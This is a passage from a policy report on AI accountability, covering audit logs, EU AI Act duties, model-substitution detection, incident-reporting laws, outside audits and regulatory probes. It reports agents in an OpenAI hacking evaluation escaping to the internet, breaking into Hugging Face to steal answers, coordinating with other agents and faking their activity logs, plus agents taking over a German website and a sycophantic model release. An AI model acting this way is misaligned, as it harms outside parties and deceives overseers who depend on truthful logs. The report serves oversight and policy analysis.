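Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. The bank could have learned from a model card whether the developer recommended the model for financial advice. But a model card describes the model at one moment, usually its release, and contains nothing about the instructions the bank wrote or the changes it made in April.

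In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) add that a model card cannot show what happened during an individual request. Their system for small language models makes four decisions about each request: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether it has found enough evidence, and whether to release the answer. It records the rule, evidence and outcome for each decision, including decisions to let something through. Such a record could show that BankGPT had found no relevant product document and that its filter released the answer anyway, which would partly explain the bad advice. However, the system handles only single questions, and a mortgage conversation may include dozens of messages.

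Tracing an answer back to the training data would explain more, but it is much harder. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, reviewed 95 publications and concluded that language models cannot currently trace their output to its original sources. Training turns the text into numerical parameters, which contain no links to the documents, and the leading developers keep their training data secret. The bank's audit trail could identify the set of old customer conversations the bank used for fine-tuning, but not which conversation, if any, taught BankGPT to recommend the wrong mortgage.

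### Four gaps in the research

Field tests are often lacking in this area. Chaturvedi and colleagues began their systematic review with 4,512 records and kept 122 studies, only 28 of which were empirical case studies. They found four persistent gaps.

Researchers call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. They also lack shared measures. Technical researchers measure how often models give false or biased answers, but hardly anyone measures whether oversight works or whether victims get redress. Technical and governance researchers have little contact with each other, and neither group looks much at differences between sectors. Researchers have argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

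An audit trail would help with the third gap, because it puts approvals and technical events in the same record. Researchers could also use it to measure, for example, the share of configuration changes that had approval. It would help much less with the first gap, because an entry stating that a committee approved a launch does not show whether anyone on the committee understood the test results.

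The review is limited because Chaturvedi and colleagues scored the studies' quality themselves. They also included preprints only in special cases, so they probably missed some of the newest technical work.

### What the EU will require, and when

The review also contains an error that could mislead a company planning its records. It states that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it entered into force, less than a week before the original deadline.

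The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for these systems only in October 2026.

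Three articles of the Act deal with logs, and the Omnibus changed their starting date but not their wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the first, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies the contents only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

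The other two articles cover retention. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, the Act's term for organisations that develop a system, or have one developed, and market or use it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial regulation already requires.

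These duties are narrower than the audit trail proposal. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or any other protection against editing, and Article 12 does not require the log to record approvals. Both retention rules cover only logs under the company's control, so a bank need not keep logs that exist only on its supplier's servers. A six-month minimum might be too short for BankGPT's customer, who complained months after the conversation.

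The scope of the duties is also uncertain. The list of sensitive uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, which might cover an assistant that estimates what a customer can afford but probably not one that only explains mortgages. Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A bank that launched BankGPT in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to make it comply.

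### Use that leaves no record

An employer can attach emitters only to systems it knows about. In a 2025 report, the browser security firm LayerX found that 67 per cent of the AI use it observed in companies went through personal accounts. Netskope, another security firm, reported in January 2026 that the share of workplace AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78 to 47 per cent in a year. It found that 62 per cent used accounts their employer managed and about 9 per cent used both kinds, so roughly 38 per cent used only personal accounts. Both firms sell products that detect this behaviour and draw their figures from their own customers, so the shares elsewhere may differ.

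A loan officer might paste a customer's income and debts into a personal chatbot account. BankGPT's audit trail would not record this, so an auditor who found the trail complete might wrongly conclude that no AI was involved.

Some services deliberately keep no record. OpenAI normally stores the requests that business customers send through its API for up to 30 days to check for misuse, but approved customers can opt out of this storage. A hospital may do so to ensure that patients' details do not remain on another company's servers. This is reasonable if the hospital keeps its own log. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to reconstruct a harmful answer. The same is true when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer and saves nothing.

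### Records that name the wrong model

A complete trail can also be wrong about which model produced an answer. When a company pays for access to a model over the internet, it sends a request with the model's name and receives only text in return. Its emitter therefore records the name of the model the company requested, even if a different model answered.

Some people buy this access through unofficial resellers because the developer does not serve their country or charges more than they can afford. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. The researchers used model fingerprinting to test 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent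 through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a failed fingerprint does not prove that a reseller swapped the model. Their results also cover only three of the 17 services. But a large fall in accuracy is dangerous whatever its cause, and buyers could rarely find out who was responsible. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

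An official supplier may also have reasons to substitute models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a company can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy of the original, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. It may also redirect requests when one model is overloaded. Quantised copies are especially hard to detect. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), earlier research found that fingerprinting misses them.

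Detection is even harder if the supplier substitutes only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each answer is according to that copy. Honest suppliers also differ from one another, because they choose different amounts of randomness, add hidden instructions or discourage repeated words, usually without telling customers. These choices tend to shift all the answers together. The test therefore adjusts for the shift shared by the whole batch, then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level. Too many such answers suggest that a second model wrote some of the text.

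When a different model answered about 10 per cent of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It falsely flagged each of 26 services that had made no substitution at most 7 per cent of the time. But in one experiment, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, the test never detected it.

This is useful for a customer who wants to check a supplier, but it would not help with BankGPT. The tester needs the model's parameters, which developers of proprietary models do not release. The result also applies to the service as a whole, so even if the bank learned that its supplier had used a different model for one answer in ten, it could not tell which model had recommended the mortgage. Only the supplier's records could establish that, unless suppliers adopt special hardware that can certify which model was run.

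Suppliers can also serve the wrong version by accident. In August 2025 Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made some of the answers worse. The company reported that September that the fault had affected 16 per cent of the model's requests in the worst hour. A customer's log from that hour would have shown the right model name and an apparently normal reply. Anthropic added that the fault was harder to find because its privacy rules had restricted engineers' access to users' conversations.

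### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit has produced the clearest conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. To prove the second claim, the newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's responses to users, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

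On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The newspaper and other publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the wishes of users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, including those who had deleted messages about their health or marriage. The order did not affect the company's main products for large businesses and universities, or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

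Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had identified, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

OpenAI maintained that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations in the sample were irrelevant to the dispute, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. The publishers replied, fairly, that calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the conversations in which it did not. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their employer, their town and their illness.

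The first order was blunt because it came after OpenAI had designed its deletion system, and the company said it had no quick way to separate relevant conversations from the rest. Deleting everything after 30 days would be just as blunt, since it would destroy evidence that victims need, such as the conversations central to the lawsuits over users' deaths.

A more proportionate rule would be to keep full conversations for a limited period and suspend deletion for particular accounts or systems once somebody complains. BankGPT's customer could then have the relevant conversation preserved without exposing everyone else's. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a related power to order companies it supervises to keep the data it needs to check whether they comply with the AI Act.

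Such a rule helps only people who discover the harm before the period ends. Mobley's earliest applications were about six years old when he sued Workday. For cases like his, a company would have to keep some information for years, perhaps the score, software version and date, while deleting the text that reveals most about the person. These records would help an auditor calculate selection rates, but not work out why the software gave any one applicant a low score.

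## Incident reports and outside audits: which harms reach a regulator

The imaginary bank searched BankGPT's records only because a customer complained. An incident reporting law requires a company to report certain harms to a public authority within a fixed time, even if no victim has noticed them. Three American states and the EU have adopted such rules for AI developers. In California, New York or the EU, developers would have had to report very few of the harms in the cases so far.

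### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report every "critical safety incident" if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident qualifies if someone is killed or injured because an outsider gained access to the model's parameters or because the developer lost control of the model. It also qualifies if a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

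The remaining trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

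New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Its final version, signed on 27 March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions and lets a new state office write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law that includes incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

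Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm but covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must report a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also report a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, including those against discrimination. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must report the incident in its place.

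Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still report serious incidents and show that it meets the requirement in another way.

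| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | Article 55 and the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The same, plus 5 days for a serious security breach |
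| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Authority in the country where the incident happened | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Set mainly by member states | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
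| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |

Article 73's start date is uncertain because of how the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the postponed sections include the rule that defines a high-risk system, and until that rule applies, it is hard to see what a provider would have to report.

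In California and New York, the attorney general enforces the law. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the RAISE Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue, so a victim in New York could not claim compensation for a developer's failure to report.

### Five cases against the triggers

The next table treats each event as if it had happened where the rules apply and after they took effect.

| Event | California and New York | Article 73 | Article 55 and the EU code |
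|---|---|---|---|
| Google's false summary | No | No | Probably not |
| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | No | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge, after the shooting | No | No | Doubtful |
| Biased hiring tool | No | Yes, if someone establishes the bias | Doubtful |
| EchoLeak, with no known theft | No | No | Probably not |
| MJ Rathbun's article | No | No | Probably not |

Google's summary damaged two companies' reputations, a harm that none of the rules lists as reportable. Search is also not a high-risk use under the AI Act. A false accusation against a named person would come closer to being reportable under the code, because EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. Any report would go to the AI Office, which, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large search engines.

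Nobody had been hurt when OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied, because it covers only incidents that already meet the law's definition, and a user's threats do not. The shooting would not have been reportable in California either. The EU rules cover deaths that a model indirectly leads to, so OpenAI would have to decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the shooting, which it and the victims are disputing in court.

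Only the hiring tool carries a fairly clear duty to report, and that duty depends on someone discovering the bias. The provider must report once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the breach. A provider that never compares results across groups may never reach that point, so without a separate duty to test, Article 73 gives it some reason not to look for bias. The entry for the code is doubtful because much hiring software does not use a general-purpose model.

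As far as Microsoft knows, no attacker used the EchoLeak flaw. If one had used it to steal personal data, EU data protection law would have been more useful than any of the newer laws, because it generally requires organisations to tell the authorities within 72 hours about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk.

Only MJ Rathbun's operator knew what the agent had been told to do, and none of the four sets of rules requires anything of a hobbyist. The companies that supplied the models may never have known about the article.

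### The OpenAI hack that California did not count

SB 53 faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026. During an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the evaluation's answers. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

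At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for three of the four triggers, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining trigger, deceiving the developer, is more arguable, because agents that fake their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state's position then depends on whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not explain.

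The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. An earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website, stayed secret until Reuters reported it. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

### Why a threshold for catastrophe excludes everyday harm

California's threshold applies to the harm from a single incident, not to all the harm a product causes. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in 100 separate conversations, its developer would not have to report any of them as a catastrophe. A chatbot that cost a million customers €600 each would also fall below the threshold, because the losses would come from a million separate incidents, and even their €600 million total is less than $1 billion.

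A reasonable argument for the high threshold is that California's reports go to an emergency office, which needs to hear quickly about a model that is out of control. If companies also had to report every time a chatbot invented a refund rule, staff could miss the serious report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies.

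This explains why everyday harms should not be reported to the emergency office, but it doesn't justify leaving them unreported. California has begun to treat one of these harms separately. SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires companies to report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure would not measure how many users came to harm, but a sudden change would give officials a reason to ask questions.

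California is also reconsidering its rules for developers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*) and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

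### Incident databases built from press reports

Two public collections record many of the harms that the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that accepts reports from anyone. Its editors check submissions and group articles about the same event under one incident number. By late 2025 they had numbered more than 1,200 incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023.

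The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Software searches news worldwide for articles about AI, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and uses language models to summarise and classify them. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could have occurred. Automation makes the monitor faster than volunteer editors, but its entries can repeat errors from the news articles or contain new ones.

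Both collections are useful for finding examples. A bank that plans to launch a chatbot can look up how other companies' chatbots have failed, and an injured person may discover that the same thing happened to someone else. But the collections are a poor measure of how common these failures are. If journalists covered one harmful event in 100 last year and one in 50 this year, the count would double without any increase in harm.

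Journalists also report some kinds of harm more than others. An agent that insults a programmer makes a good story, and the programmer in this case wrote about it himself. A rejected job applicant usually has nothing to tell a journalist, since the bias appears only in the employer's data. Mobley's case became news because he sued. When a database draws on articles about lawsuits, it may list an allegation for years before a court decides whether it is true.

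Developers' records suggest that the press misses many incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published in September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and the companies may define an incident differently from the databases. But outsiders cannot tell which are serious without seeing the records.

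### What an outside auditor needs to see

A reporting duty depends on the company recognising an incident and disclosing it. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly what has happened. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

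An outside audit can reduce this reliance if the auditor has enough access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, or train it further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. The paper also describes access to the developer's documents, training data, code and internal test results.

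The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor could find sycophancy by talking to a chatbot for long enough, but would have needed the testers' comments and the minutes of the decision to find out why OpenAI released the sycophantic update in April 2025. An audit of a deployed product also requires the deployer's records, because the developer's files may not show which instructions a deployer such as a bank has added.

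A company can limit an outside audit by agreeing restrictions with the auditors, as OpenAI did in the review of the Hugging Face attack. It let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they published their findings in late August 2026. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

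Their report was still valuable, and much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from it. But it leaves out what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which matters most for deciding whether the company was careless.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what an audit can certify

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows that when plants chose and paid their auditors as usual, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

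For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Auditing a language model is harder than measuring smoke because experts disagree about what to measure, which if anything gives an auditor who depends on the audited company more room to be lenient.

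Financial auditing uses a less drastic arrangement. Large American companies pay their own auditors, but independent directors must choose them, and a public oversight board inspects their work. No equivalent board inspects AI auditors. California has taken a first step with SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by requiring annual audits. Under SB 53, large developers need only publish how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were with each new model.

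Even an independent auditor with full access can certify only that a developer followed its own procedures, or that a particular version of a model passed particular tests on a particular date. If an agent attacks no outsiders in 3,000 test tasks drawn at random from real use, its true attack rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would attack outsiders about 1,000 times a day. The certificate would also be weak evidence of how the next version of the model would behave, or how the same model would behave in a product that gives it different tools.

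### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only a start.

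The companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to prevent their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

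These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they leave open what the auditor may see and whether the public will learn the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

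The accord also focuses on models that act against their designers' intentions. An audit with that focus might reveal that an agent tends to attack strangers, but it need not check whether a hiring tool discriminates or a search summary is true. Neither Workday nor Microsoft, whose product contained the EchoLeak flaw, has signed the accord. A company that breaks its promise would probably face embarrassment, though a consumer protection agency may also be able to enforce a promise made publicly.

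### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

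The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no threshold of 50 deaths. If a company told customers that its agents were under control while its staff were reporting otherwise, that could be deceptive even if nobody was hurt. The agency can also ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue, such as which managers knew about an incident and what they did next. A company can refuse to answer a journalist or a hired auditor, but a court can enforce the FTC's demands, which makes the agency a forum in Bovens's full sense.

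An investigation starts after the event and covers only the companies the agency chooses. The documents normally stay confidential unless the agency brings a case, and the agency may close the investigation without publishing its findings. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general rule, but it can seek an order that changes the company's conduct, and then penalties if the company breaks the order. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so the process may influence a developer well before any finding.

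### The case for and against mandatory disclosure

The main argument for making companies disclose incidents is that nobody else can. OpenAI knew about the German website, but the site's owner would have had great difficulty tracing the agents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but leave people unprotected if they wait. Incident reports give them evidence for later rules.

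Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that publishes 10 incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that has had 50 and published none. This may be one reason OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Critics reply that mandatory reports can become mere paperwork. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives an example: large developers must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, even when nothing has changed. It argues that these summaries will be useful only if officials analyse them and share what they learn. A broader reporting duty would create more paperwork, which small companies would find hardest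 to afford.

Publishing a detailed account of a prompt injection before the flaw is fixed would help attackers. To limit this risk, California exempts incident reports from public records requests and publishes only anonymous totals, with the first annual summary due from 1 January 2027. This protects security, but it also prevents injured people from using the state's files to find out what happened.

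Companies may also investigate less if every finding becomes evidence against them. American aviation has a partial solution to this problem. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so it encourages people to report near misses without excusing serious harm. A similar rule could have protected Microsoft if it had promptly reported EchoLeak to a regulator, while still letting customers sue over any actual data theft.

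For everyday harms, a periodic count seems more practical than a report on each one. British banks already send the financial regulator figures on customer complaints twice a year, and the regulator publishes them for firms that receive many. If banks had to count complaints about their chatbots separately, a regulator could notice that one chatbot drew ten times as many as another and demand its logs. The count would include the mother who lost €600 but probably not Mobley, because few people complain about a score they never saw. A regulator would need selection rates from employers or their software suppliers to find a case like his.
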